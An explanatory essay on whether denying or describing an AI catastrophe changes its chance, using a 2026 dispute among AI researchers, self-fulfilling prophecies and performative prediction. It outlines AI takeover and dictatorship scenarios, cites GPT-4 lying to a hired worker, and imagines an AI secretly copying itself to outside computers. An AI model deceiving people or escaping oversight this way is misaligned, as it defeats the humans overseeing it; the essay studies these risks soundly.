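# Does denying that an AI catastrophe is possible make it less likely?

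## What the dispute is about

Some people who build artificial intelligence think it could one day cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. They argue that governments, companies and the public must treat this as a real possibility, because people won't act to prevent a disaster they don't expect. Others answer that no such disaster is coming, or that talking about it is itself harmful. The dispute is partly about what AI could do, and partly about whether believing in a catastrophe, denying it or describing it changes the chance that it happens.

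Suppose Ruth describes a future in which AI systems escape human control and kill everyone, and says she is doing so to help people prevent it. Tom says it cannot happen. Ines says Ruth should stop because stories like hers do harm. Ruth and Tom disagree about whether this could happen. Ines does not yet contradict either of them, since someone can think a story is harmful whether or not she thinks it could come true. In real arguments, the same person sometimes says both that the catastrophe is impossible and that people should stop describing it, and it is not obvious whether those two claims fit together.

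### The quarrel of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He left after a summer of failures to contain AI systems and during a new push in Congress to ban superintelligent AI (Hajdari, 2026). Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Two days later, the main post had more than 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

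Colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (making AI systems act as their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported that he considered the risk from present models low but feared what might come once AI systems start to build their own successors. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable models, wrote that more senior employees at AI developers tended to worry more.

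The backlash was quick and came from people who agree on little else. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" (Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*, 2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called the rhetoric deranged and wanted the companies to stop building the systems they were warning about. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that the people spreading such fears must have ulterior motives (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026).

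Each side questioned the other's motives. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), critics accused the laboratories of inflating their valuations and inviting regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before any of his equity vested. Huang has interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips the industry runs on. None of this shows how likely a catastrophe is, because people with a financial interest can still be right.

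### What people are afraid of

In this report, a scenario is a description of events that end in catastrophe. Newspapers widely covered the extinction scenario in September. In a typical version, a laboratory trains an AI system that designs better successors faster than people can check them. A later system, pursuing goals nobody chose, ends human resistance and then kills everyone.

AI could make a tyranny last even if the AI systems always obey their operators. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems did the surveillance, policing and fighting instead, the ruling group would no longer need anyone else's cooperation, and its rule might last for centuries because no revolt or mutiny could end it.

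An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. For example, a civilisation might run trillions of digital minds as labour, in conditions that are agony for them, without ever asking whether they feel anything. This could happen only if software can suffer, which many philosophers doubt.

Possible AI catastrophes differ in whether anyone would want them. Nobody wants the extinction scenario that worries Hubinger, and developers would try hard to avoid it. But an AI-backed dictatorship would benefit at least one person, who might be interested in a description of it. The two outcomes also call for different precautions, and someone who finds a machine takeover absurd may easily imagine a dictatorship.

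### Four acts that go by one name

People who say that society must "acknowledge" a danger may mean any of four things: believing that a scenario is possible, saying so in public, describing it in detail, or preparing for it. The September quarrel includes examples of each occurring without the others.

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. Hubinger and Marks did warn publicly, but they gave almost no detail, and the editors at Axios complained that such vague warnings are impossible to check.

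Newport gave the most detail. He thought the researchers were nervous about programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action and then carry it out blindly. Such a program would have hacking tools, a model stripped of its safeguards, few limits on what it may execute, and days to run without supervision. Newport does not believe that these agents can, on their own, become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence, but he does expect serious harm of a more ordinary kind.

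Huang sees no chance that the world will end by 2030, but he still calls safety concerns legitimate and wants AI companies to put engineering resources into safety and verification. He therefore supports preparing for at least some failures, even though he rejects the prediction of catastrophe.

So an argument for one of these acts may not support the others. Ruth might need to convince only a few hundred engineers and officials, in which case she doesn't need a vivid public story. Ines objects to speaking about a catastrophe, and perhaps to describing it vividly, but she could accept people privately believing it is possible or quietly preparing for it.

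Not acknowledging a scenario can also mean denying it, staying silent about it or giving it a low probability. Denial means asserting or assuming that the scenario cannot happen. People who stay silent may hold any belief about it, as the executives in Coxon's account show. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study how people reason about future technologies, cite the usual formula for risk, which is the amount of loss times the probability that it occurs. If the chance of extinction is one in a thousand, the expected loss is eight million lives, counting only the eight billion people now alive. If the chance is zero, the expected loss is zero, however many people would die. A person who gives a low estimate therefore still has a reason to spend money on precautions, while a person who denies the scenario does not.

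It is hard to tell from outside whether someone thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible or only unlikely. An official might leave an AI takeover out of an emergency plan because they think it cannot happen, or because they think it is too unlikely to justify the cost of preparing for it.

### Three positions

Those who want to acknowledge the danger so that it can be prevented blame a race between developers. Marks wrote that developers carry on despite the risk because they have commercial incentives and believe they are competing against less responsible developers. Many of their staff, he wrote, desperately want to slow down. On this view, a company that slows down alone only falls behind, so companies have to slow down together, and people will not agree to restrain something they do not regard as dangerous. In interviews collected in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic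 Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon called incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, warning shots that make agreements on pace among American laboratories more thinkable. He also floated a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

A second group would rather not draw more attention to the scenario. Huang is its best-known spokesman. He told the interviewer Ezra Klein that doom predictions could frighten young people out of going to college, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions*. In an earlier podcast, covered in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*, he said that a flood of pessimism scares people away from investments that would make AI safer, though he also called it too simplistic to dismiss the pessimists entirely. Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*,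 complained that Coxon's warning left the public anxious and with no idea what to do. Academic critics, as summarised by Bareis and colleagues, also object that talk of lost control uses up money, thought and regulatory effort that could go to harms already present, such as the market power of the largest technology firms or the AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups.

The anxiety, abandoned degrees and neglected present harms in these complaints would matter even if the chance of catastrophe stayed the same. Huang's point about investment concerns that chance, because less safety work would presumably make AI more dangerous. Two other worries also concern it: that a warning may give somebody the idea, and that stories about murderous machines end up in the text AI systems learn from.

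People in the third camp reject the scenario as fiction, and their case starts with how such stories are told. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that OpenAI's GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle, hired a human online and lied to him about having poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* checked the story against the transcripts and found that the researchers had told the model to hire a human and had given it the account, a false name and a credit card. The model did produce the lie, but the essay attributes this to statistical patterns in the training text, which has many examples of visually impaired people struggling with such puzzles.

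The essay also challenges the argument behind the stories. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself intermediate goals will realise that it must survive to reach the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people do not work this way. Someone who goes to fetch a coffee does not first gather the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop her. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects less to the numbers than to how the debate is framed. In his view, the industry has imposed a story in which its own genius makes its products so dangerous, and journalists have let insiders set the terms.

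Some sceptics don't go as far as Tom. Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support. But they still conclude that such futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible.

### Belief, chance and the word "impossible"

Hinton has put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10 to 20 per cent, though he has also said that such estimates are a wild guess. Huang objected that the figure has no grounding in science, so the two men disagree less on that point than they seem to. Both are talking about a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects something. The actual chance of collapse depends instead on what the machines, laws, companies and people are really like.

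The chance of an event is different from anyone's belief about it. If a bent coin lands heads seven times in ten, a stranger who has never seen it tossed might reasonably but wrongly put the chance of heads at 50%. Correcting her belief would not change how often the coin lands heads. Likewise, if Hinton's number is a guess, the actual chance of an AI catastrophe may equally be lower or higher than he thinks.

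Estimates should also be given with the period and outcome they cover. Hubinger's is for human extinction over ten years, Huang's estimate of zero runs only to 2030, and Hinton's is for the collapse of society. The three men plainly disagree, but one person could hold all three estimates without contradiction.

Unlike the chance that a coin lands heads, the chance of an AI catastrophe may depend on what people believe about it. Those people include the ones who build, fund and regulate AI, and their beliefs may affect what they do.

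The word "impossible" has two senses here. A scenario is strictly impossible if it cannot happen whatever anyone does or says, just as a machine cannot run for ever without energy. It is conditionally impossible if it cannot happen as long as some condition holds. For example, a pistol cannot fire while its safety catch is on, but it is still dangerous because the catch can be released.

Most claims in the September quarrel that sound like strict impossibility include a condition or a date. Huang's includes a date. Coxon himself told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. His claim depends on models staying roughly as capable as they are. The *Quanta* essay concludes that there is no reason to fear AI systems developing a will to live and destroying humanity to avoid being shut down, unless people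 tell them to. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist consulted for the essay, thinks an artefact would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and can fail. Today's language models have no such body, but he does not find it inconceivable that someone might build an artefact with one.

Even where such a condition holds, a catastrophe may not depend on it. Mitchell, who thinks the talk of self-preserving machines rests on a mistake about intelligence, told Quanta Magazine that systems operating in the real world with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects even if they were only role-playing.

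## When belief changes the chance of a catastrophe

Astronomers' predictions don't change an asteroid's orbit, but a traffic forecast can change the traffic. If a radio station forecasts a jam for Friday at five, some drivers leave early or stay at home, and the road may be clear. Forecasting a bank run makes one more likely, because it gives depositors a reason to withdraw their money, and a bank run happens when many depositors do that at once.

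A forecast can change the chance of an event if anyone who hears it can make the event more or less likely. The American sociologist Robert Merton thought this happened only in human affairs. Astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet do not influence its path, he wrote in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), but a rumour about a bank can ruin it. Yet forecasts could also affect the path of an asteroid. If engineers learned decades in advance that one was going to hit the Earth, they might be able to push it aside, and the chance of an impact would then depend on whether governments believed the astronomers. People who hear forecasts of an AI catastrophe can clearly affect its chance too, but it is much less clear whether the forecasts make it more or less likely.

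### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

Merton explained the idea with a fictional bank, the Last National, which is flourishing in 1932. One Wednesday its president notices factory workers queuing at the counters, though they don't get paid until Saturday. Depositors have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent, and each wants to withdraw his money before the others do. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so by the end of Thursday the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent.

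A self-fulfilling prophecy, as Merton defined it, starts as a false belief and leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In his example, a rumour of insolvency ruins a solvent bank that would otherwise have lasted for years. If the bank had already been bankrupt, the rumour would only have made it close sooner. In both cases the bank closes, and whoever predicted it can claim to have been right all along. If an AI-backed dictatorship arose after years of warnings about one, historians would find it just as hard to tell whether the warnings had been perceptive or had helped to cause it.

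Precautions can fulfil a prophecy. In another of Merton's examples, two countries become convinced that war is inevitable. Each arms in self-defence, mistakes the other's defensive moves for preparations to attack, and arms further, until the expectation of war helps to cause one. According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the philosopher Karl Popper later called this kind of process the "Oedipus effect". The name fits because Oedipus's father abandoned him to escape a prophecy that his son would kill him, so Oedipus didn't recognise his father when they later met, and killed him.

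Merton discussed the opposite case only in a footnote. A "suicidal prophecy," or self-defeating forecast, changes what people do so much that the predicted event doesn't happen. The traffic forecast is an example.

To explain why some forecasts fulfil themselves and others defeat themselves, the economist Alfonso Palacio-Vera looks at how people respond to what they expect others to do (*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, 2023). He calls people who do the opposite "hermits" and people who do the same "trackers". Drivers are hermits because they prefer roads that others avoid, while depositors are trackers because they withdraw their money when they expect others to. When people decide whether to contribute to a common good, a hermit contributes if she thinks it is in danger because too few others are contributing, but a tracker contributes only if she expects others to.

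If Samuel Marks is right about why AI developers keep racing, each developer tends to do what it expects the others to do. A confident forecast that every laboratory will race would then encourage each of them to race, and a credible forecast that they will all slow down would encourage each to slow down. A safety engineer may respond to the same danger in the opposite way, working harder on it the more she thinks everyone else is neglecting it.

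Merton thought people could escape a self-fulfilling prophecy only by giving up the belief that started it, but he didn't think they could stop believing it just by deciding to. He also expected little from public education campaigns.

### Can a published forecast be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting with the tools of theory and statistics was impossible, because businesses and investors would react to a respected forecaster's published prediction and so change what he was trying to predict. The computer scientists Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, who retell this history in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), credit two 1954 papers with the first formal answer. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, was about prices, and Herbert Simon's paper was about elections, in which a poll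 may draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog.

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them to herself. They asked whether a public prediction could alter events and still come true. The answer depends on the response function R, where R(f) is the actual chance of the event after people react to a public forecast of probability f. The forecast is accurate if R(f) = f, in which case f is called a fixed point of R.

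Simon's argument that an accurate forecast exists can be shown on a graph. The horizontal axis is the published forecast and the vertical axis is the resulting chance, both running from 0 to 100%. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the forecast and the chance are equal. R is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. It must start on or above the diagonal, because no chance is lower than 0%, and end on or below it, because no chance is higher than 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at any such point is still accurate after publication.

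A forecaster may be unable to publish an accurate number if the chance of catastrophe changes abruptly when her forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose that a government ignores any forecast of catastrophe below 30%, but at 30% or above starts an emergency programme that cuts the chance from 40% to 10%. Any forecast below 30% leaves the chance at 40%, and any forecast of 30% or more reduces it to 10%, so no forecast she publishes can be accurate. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy gives a similar example in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*. He argues that nobody can publicly predict the date of a financial crash, because investors who believed the prediction would sell at once and cause the crash early.

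In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg still held that at least one correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases. But J. S. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data. Even if a correct forecast exists, someone has to find it, and Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe her. This is hard to know even when forecasting the price of wheat, and harder for a catastrophe that has never happened.

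### Two worked cases

Two simple response functions, with made-up numbers, illustrate how belief could lower or raise the chance of a catastrophe. In the first, people respond to a warning by taking precautions, so R(f) = 0.4 − 0.5f. In the second, expecting the catastrophe makes it more likely, perhaps because each laboratory decides that it may as well be the one to build the dangerous system, so R(f) = 0.05 + 0.6f.

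| Published forecast | Actual chance if people take precautions | Actual chance if expectation feeds the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 5% |
| 12.5% | 33.75% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 17% |
| 26.7% | 26.7% | 21% |
| 40% | 20% | 29% |
| 80% | 0% | 53% |

Start with the world of precautions. If experts announce 40%, people take the warning seriously and the actual chance falls to 20%. Critics will then say the experts exaggerated, and about the number they'll be correct. But if the experts had announced 0%, nobody would have done anything and the chance would have been 40%. The only accurate forecast solves f = 0.4 − 0.5f, which gives f = 0.4/1.5, or about 27%. (The formula holds up to a forecast of 80%, where the chance reaches zero and stays there.)

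In the other world, an announcement of 40% produces a chance of 29%. The accurate forecast solves f = 0.05 + 0.6f, so f = 0.05/0.4 = 12.5%. An announcement of 0% produces a chance of 5%, the lowest that any announcement can produce. Denial does make the catastrophe less likely here, as Ines might hope. But the claim that it cannot happen is still false if it has a 5% chance of happening, even if making the claim is the reason the chance is not 12.5%.

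The remaining 5% is the danger that doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. For Merton's bank, it would be the chance of failing through bad loans. The formula treats that part as constant, which favors denial, because engineers who believed a catastrophe was impossible might drop the checks that keep the figure at 5%. R would then have a different shape. A real response function would probably mix the two worlds, since the same warning can make one reader more careful and another more reckless, and the net effect is what matters.

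R can also have several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A newspaper's AI forecasts the probability p of a run on a certain bank, readers react, and the actual probability becomes p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. 60% is a tipping point. If the newspaper publishes 50%, the actual chance is slightly lower, at 47.6%, and if it publishes 70%, the chance is slightly higher, at 71.8%. An editor could not choose between the three accurate forecasts from facts about the bank alone, but one who wanted to be honest and do the least harm would print 10%.

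An AI catastrophe might have more than one accurate forecast, as a bank run can. There is only one if each extra percentage point on the forecast changes the actual chance by less than a point in either direction. Both straight-line examples meet that condition, but nobody knows whether the response to AI forecasts does.

### Accurate forecasts and safe ones

Interest in these questions revived when machine-learning researchers noticed that their models had the same problem. When a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site puts the video at the top of the page, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues called predictions performative if they influence what they are meant to predict.

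Engineers deal with this by retraining: they release a model, collect new data, fit the model again and repeat. A forecaster can do the same, on paper, in the world of precautions. She publishes 0% and sees a chance of 40%, publishes 40% and sees 20%, then publishes 20% and sees 30%. After that she gets 25%, 27.5% and so on, halving her error each time until she settles near 26.7%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because the data that follow it give no reason to change it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proved that a broad class of learning procedures ends up at such points.

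The process can also fail. If R(f) = 0.6 − 1.2f, people overreact to forecasts. A forecaster who starts at 30% finds that the risk is now 24%, but updating to 24% raises it to 31.2%, and updating again lowers it to 22.6%. The swings between alarm and complacency keep widening. A more basic problem for AI is that retraining needs repeated outcomes. A traffic service gets new data every rush hour, but after human extinction no one would be left to update the forecast.

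Even a stable forecast may be a poor one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which a stable model performs arbitrarily worse than the best available one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say a forecaster can predict well either by learning how the world is or by steering it towards a state that is easier to predict.

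Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can encourage them to steer the outcome. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If forecasts have no influence on the outcome, forecasters score best on average by stating what they believe. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is generally not true when forecasts do influence the outcome, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate.

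In the examples above, a forecaster can get a lower average penalty by giving an inaccurate forecast. Where expectation feeds the danger, an honest forecast of 12.5% gets an average penalty of 0.109. If she denies the danger and says 0%, the event happens 5% of the time and her penalty is only 0.05. Where expectation prompts precautions, her best forecast is a slight exaggeration: she says 32.5%, and the actual chance is 23.75%. In both cases the incentives happen to favour safety. But in the newspaper's case, the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% each get a penalty of 0.09, while the lowest penalty, 0.054, comes from announcing that a bank run is certain, which causes one 94.6% of the time.

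Forecasters can care about things other than their score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a doctor who predicts that a patient will develop a disease hopes to prevent it and be proved wrong. Somebody who warns of an AI catastrophe is in the same position. In the world of precautions, she could drive the chance to zero by announcing 80%. This may justify exaggerating once, but R depends on how far people believe the forecaster. If the disasters she predicts never arrive, people may stop listening to her, even if her warnings prevented them.

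### The balance for a single warning

Many warnings contain no probability at all, and the person deciding whether to speak is seldom choosing a number. Ruth, who wants to describe her scenario, needs to compare speaking with keeping quiet. A simple formula for the risk if she speaks is

risk = b(1 − qr) + e

Here b is the risk if she stays silent, and q is the chance that her speaking leads people to take a precaution they would not otherwise have taken. r is the share of the risk that the precaution would remove, and e is the risk she adds by drawing more attention to the scenario, for example by giving someone the idea.

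Suppose b is 10%, q is 0.3, r is 0.5 and e is half a percentage point. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A 30% chance of halving the risk lowers it by 15% on average, from 10% to 8.5%. Adding e brings it to 9%, which is still below 10%, so Ruth should speak. Speaking leaves the risk unchanged when e equals b × q × r, which is 1.5 points. If describing the scenario adds more risk than that, Ines is right and Ruth should keep quiet.

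Small changes to q matter a great deal. With q at 0.05, the expected benefit is a quarter of a point, and the same warning raises the risk to 10.25%. Much of the September quarrel is about how large q is. The *Fortune* reporter complained that Coxon had given the public nothing to do, which was in effect a claim that q was low. Coxon presumably thinks that recent incidents have raised it.

Tom's denial can also lower q. If he persuades enough people that the catastrophe is impossible, they will be less willing to act on Ruth's warning. If q falls from 0.3 to 0.1, her warning no longer reduces the risk, which stays at exactly 10%. Tom would have cancelled the benefit of a useful warning without making AI itself any more dangerous.

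The formula assumes that precautions help, but the two countries in Merton's example took precautions that made war more likely. With r at −0.2, Ruth's warning would raise the risk to 11.1%. The formula also compares only one act of speaking with silence by that speaker. Coxon's main post reached so many people that another article repeating it would probably change very little, for better or worse. If b is zero, there is no benefit to set against e, which matters for people who call the scenario impossible.

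### Changing an estimate and changing the chance

If Tom reads a sceptical essay and lowers his estimate of the danger from 20% to zero, that alone doesn't change the danger, just as a changed estimate didn't alter the bent coin's odds. His estimate is a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, and it can affect the danger only if he says or does something different because of it.

Estimates and chances are easy to confuse because they often fall together. A doctor writes to tell a patient that she is likely to have a stroke. If she takes her tablets, her chance of a stroke goes down, and she should lower her estimate to match. If she instead throws the letter away and persuades herself that she is fine, her estimate goes down and she feels just as relieved, but her chance of a stroke stays the same.

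Lowering an estimate can even raise the chance of a catastrophe. In the world of precautions, a forecast of 40% brought the chance down to 20%. If someone then truthfully reports that the chance is 20% and people relax, it rises to 30%. The 20% depended on the precautions people took out of fear, but the reporter treated it as a fact about AI alone. A law or design change that stays in place when the fear fades would prevent this rise, because it changes the response function itself.

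Bank runs are the best example for the view that denying a danger can reduce it, because the danger comes largely from depositors' belief that the bank will fail. If all the depositors calm down, a solvent bank is safe. But one calm depositor can't save it, and a bank that has lent its money to people who will never repay will fail even if everybody trusts it. So anyone who proposes to make AI safer by persuading people not to fear it has to claim that most of the danger comes from the fear.

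### Dupuy's fated catastrophe

Dupuy thinks that ordinary warnings fail because people can know that a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it, a problem that has little to do with probabilities. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he attributes this disbelief to the common idea that the future is unreal until it happens and so contains nothing to fear. *Living with Uncertainty*, an essay on nanotechnology, takes up the same theme and cites the researcher David Fleming's observation that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution.

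His remedy is to treat the catastrophe as fated in order to avert it. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* he retells a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he dresses in mourning and tells a crowd in the city that he is grieving for them because they all died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false."

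An ordinary warning describes one of several possible futures. For example, the French traffic service Bison futé tells drivers when the roads will be busy. As Dupuy explains in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), it is really announcing what would happen if drivers kept to their plans, so there is no paradox when they change them and the jam doesn't appear. A prophet, however, claims to describe the only future there will be. To be right, he has to pick a fixed point, meaning a future that people will still bring about after hearing his prophecy.

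This can work for good futures. Dupuy's example is French five-year planning, which tried to describe a future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to work towards. A prophet of catastrophe, however, wants to be wrong. He announces 100% and hopes that the response function will give a result close to 0%, which is as far from a fixed point as a forecast can get. Dupuy says that the prophet has to use the logic of self-fulfilling forecasts to solve a problem about self-defeating ones.

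Dupuy calls it absurd to simply regard the catastrophe as certain, though some French writers who predict the collapse of industrial society have credited him with that view. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote that collapse was certain around 2030 and that people could now change its course only marginally. Readers who believe this have no reason to try to prevent it. Dupuy thinks blissful optimists do the same damage. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who argued that people who are certain of war help bring it about, while people who are certain of peace grow careless and drift into war.

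Dupuy instead proposes a fixed future that contains both the catastrophe and its avoidance, with as little weight as possible on the catastrophe. His model is the near miss. During the Cold War the world came close to nuclear war dozens of times. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the 1960s, concluded that the world had survived by luck. Dupuy suggests that the close calls may also have protected it by keeping people frightened enough to be careful.

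The main objection is that this position is inconsistent. The economist Olivier Godard made it in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme* (2006), where he examined several kinds of catastrophism, including Dupuy's, and found that they contradict themselves. If someone can prevent a catastrophe, it is not fated. Dupuy accepts much of this. On his account of fated time, anything that never happens is impossible. A catastrophe that people avoided would therefore have been impossible all along, and it is hard to see why they should have feared it.

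Dupuy puts a small weight on catastrophe to solve this problem. If the weight is a probability, he is announcing a very small chance of disaster, and people already ignore warnings of that kind. He says it is not a probability, but then it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on protection.

He could be right that people fail to believe what they know even if the metaphysics is wrong. The parable does not depend on the metaphysics either, because the carpenter who comes to Noah's door thinks that the deaths will happen unless somebody builds a boat, not that they are fated.

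## The argument that prevention begins with acknowledgement

If the carpenter who came to Noah's door had been sure that no flood could come, he would presumably have stayed at home. People who want governments and companies to acknowledge an AI catastrophe argue along the same lines:

1. Precaution costs something.
2. Some precautions would make the catastrophe less likely or less harmful.
3. People pay for a precaution only if they expect it to prevent more harm than it costs.
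4. Someone who rules the catastrophe out expects a precaution against it to prevent nothing.
5. So whoever rules the catastrophe out will not pay.

Ruling out an AI catastrophe leaves the risk unchanged if the people who rule it out run the company or ministry that would have to pay for prevention. The argument concerns what those people believe, or at least what they plan for.

Precautions usually take resources. OpenAI now runs systems that watch its models for signs of hacking and other unauthorised actions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the watched models use to do their work. A few precautions take no extra resources or bring other benefits that make up for them, and people who deny the danger may take those anyway.

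### How likely is likely enough?

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody takes a certain precaution, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the precaution and r, as before, the share of the risk it removes. Without the precaution the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − r)L, so the precaution saves prL on average. That is more than it costs when

p > C/(rL)

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would halve the risk of a $10 billion loss. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss without it is greater than 1 million / (0.5 × 10 billion), or 1 in 5,000. A manager who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 expects to save $5 million by spending $1 million. A manager who puts it at 1 in 100,000 expects to save only $50,000 and should keep the money, even though he accepts that the loss is possible. A manager who is certain that the loss cannot happen expects to save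 nothing, so he would not pay for any precaution.

The threshold for taking a risk seriously falls as the possible loss grows. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) offered his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for this principle, which he wanted to be as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and dismissed such talk as fearmongering. Price was hardly neutral, having been academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, but his argument doesn't depend on the danger being real.

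Price starts from the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that the burden of proof should depend on how bad a mistake would be. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because it would be much worse to send home someone who was. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. With AI, wrongly dismissing the danger could kill eight billion people, while wrongly taking it seriously would do far less harm. Price concludes that people who want to set the danger aside need a much stronger case than people who want to look into it. He says *Nature*'s editors cannot have had the expertise to be as sure as they would need to be.

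His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in its booster rockets, warned that the cold could make the seals fail. NASA officials scorned the warning, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven crew members. NASA's management had been aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. The $1 million precaution above would have seemed well worth its cost at the engineers' figure but not at the managers'.

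Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. This limit is hard to apply because it is not obvious what corresponds to a flight, and one in 10 million per year is a very different standard from one in 10 million per model.

The slogan also leaves out C, the cost of prevention. Price mostly asks for attention, which even a small chance of catastrophe would justify. Halting AI development would require far more. Suppose a halt would cost $10 trillion and halve the risk of extinction, and count each of eight billion lives as worth $1 million. The halt would be worth it if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 400. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is well above that, but someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 could take the danger seriously and still oppose a halt.

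Price asks dismissive experts whether they have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. A sceptic might be 99% sure of her argument that an AI takeover cannot happen, but put the chance of a takeover at 5% if that argument failed. Her overall estimate should then be 1% of 5%, or 1 in 2,000, which is still above the 1 in 5,000 that would justify the $1 million precaution. If she rounds her estimate down to zero, she will reject a precaution that her own beliefs support.

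### Why zero is different from very small

Bayes' rule tells people how far to change a belief when they learn something new. If H is a hypothesis and E is the new evidence,

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, the right-hand side is zero however strong the evidence is. A belief of exactly zero can never rise.

Suppose Tom puts the chance of an AI takeover at zero and a colleague puts it at one in a million. Engineers then discover an AI system secretly copying itself to outside computers, which would be a thousand times more likely if a takeover were coming than if it were not. The colleague should now put the chance at about 1 in 1,000. If a second, independent discovery is equally strong evidence, she should raise it to about 1 in 2. Tom's estimate stays at zero, so he has to attribute both discoveries to coincidence.

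Few people follow Bayes' rule that strictly. Tom could admit he was wrong to say zero and start again from a small number. When Huang says there is a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030, he may mean a chance too small to bother with, which evidence could still raise.

Someone who is certain that an AI catastrophe is impossible has no reason to look for evidence of the danger. Testing an AI system for dangerous abilities costs money, and no result would change their decisions. If they control the budget, the test that would have shown they were wrong may never happen.

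### Describing a catastrophe before estimating its chance

People can't estimate the probability of something they haven't thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central problem in assessing the risks of the most advanced AI. They also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has happened.

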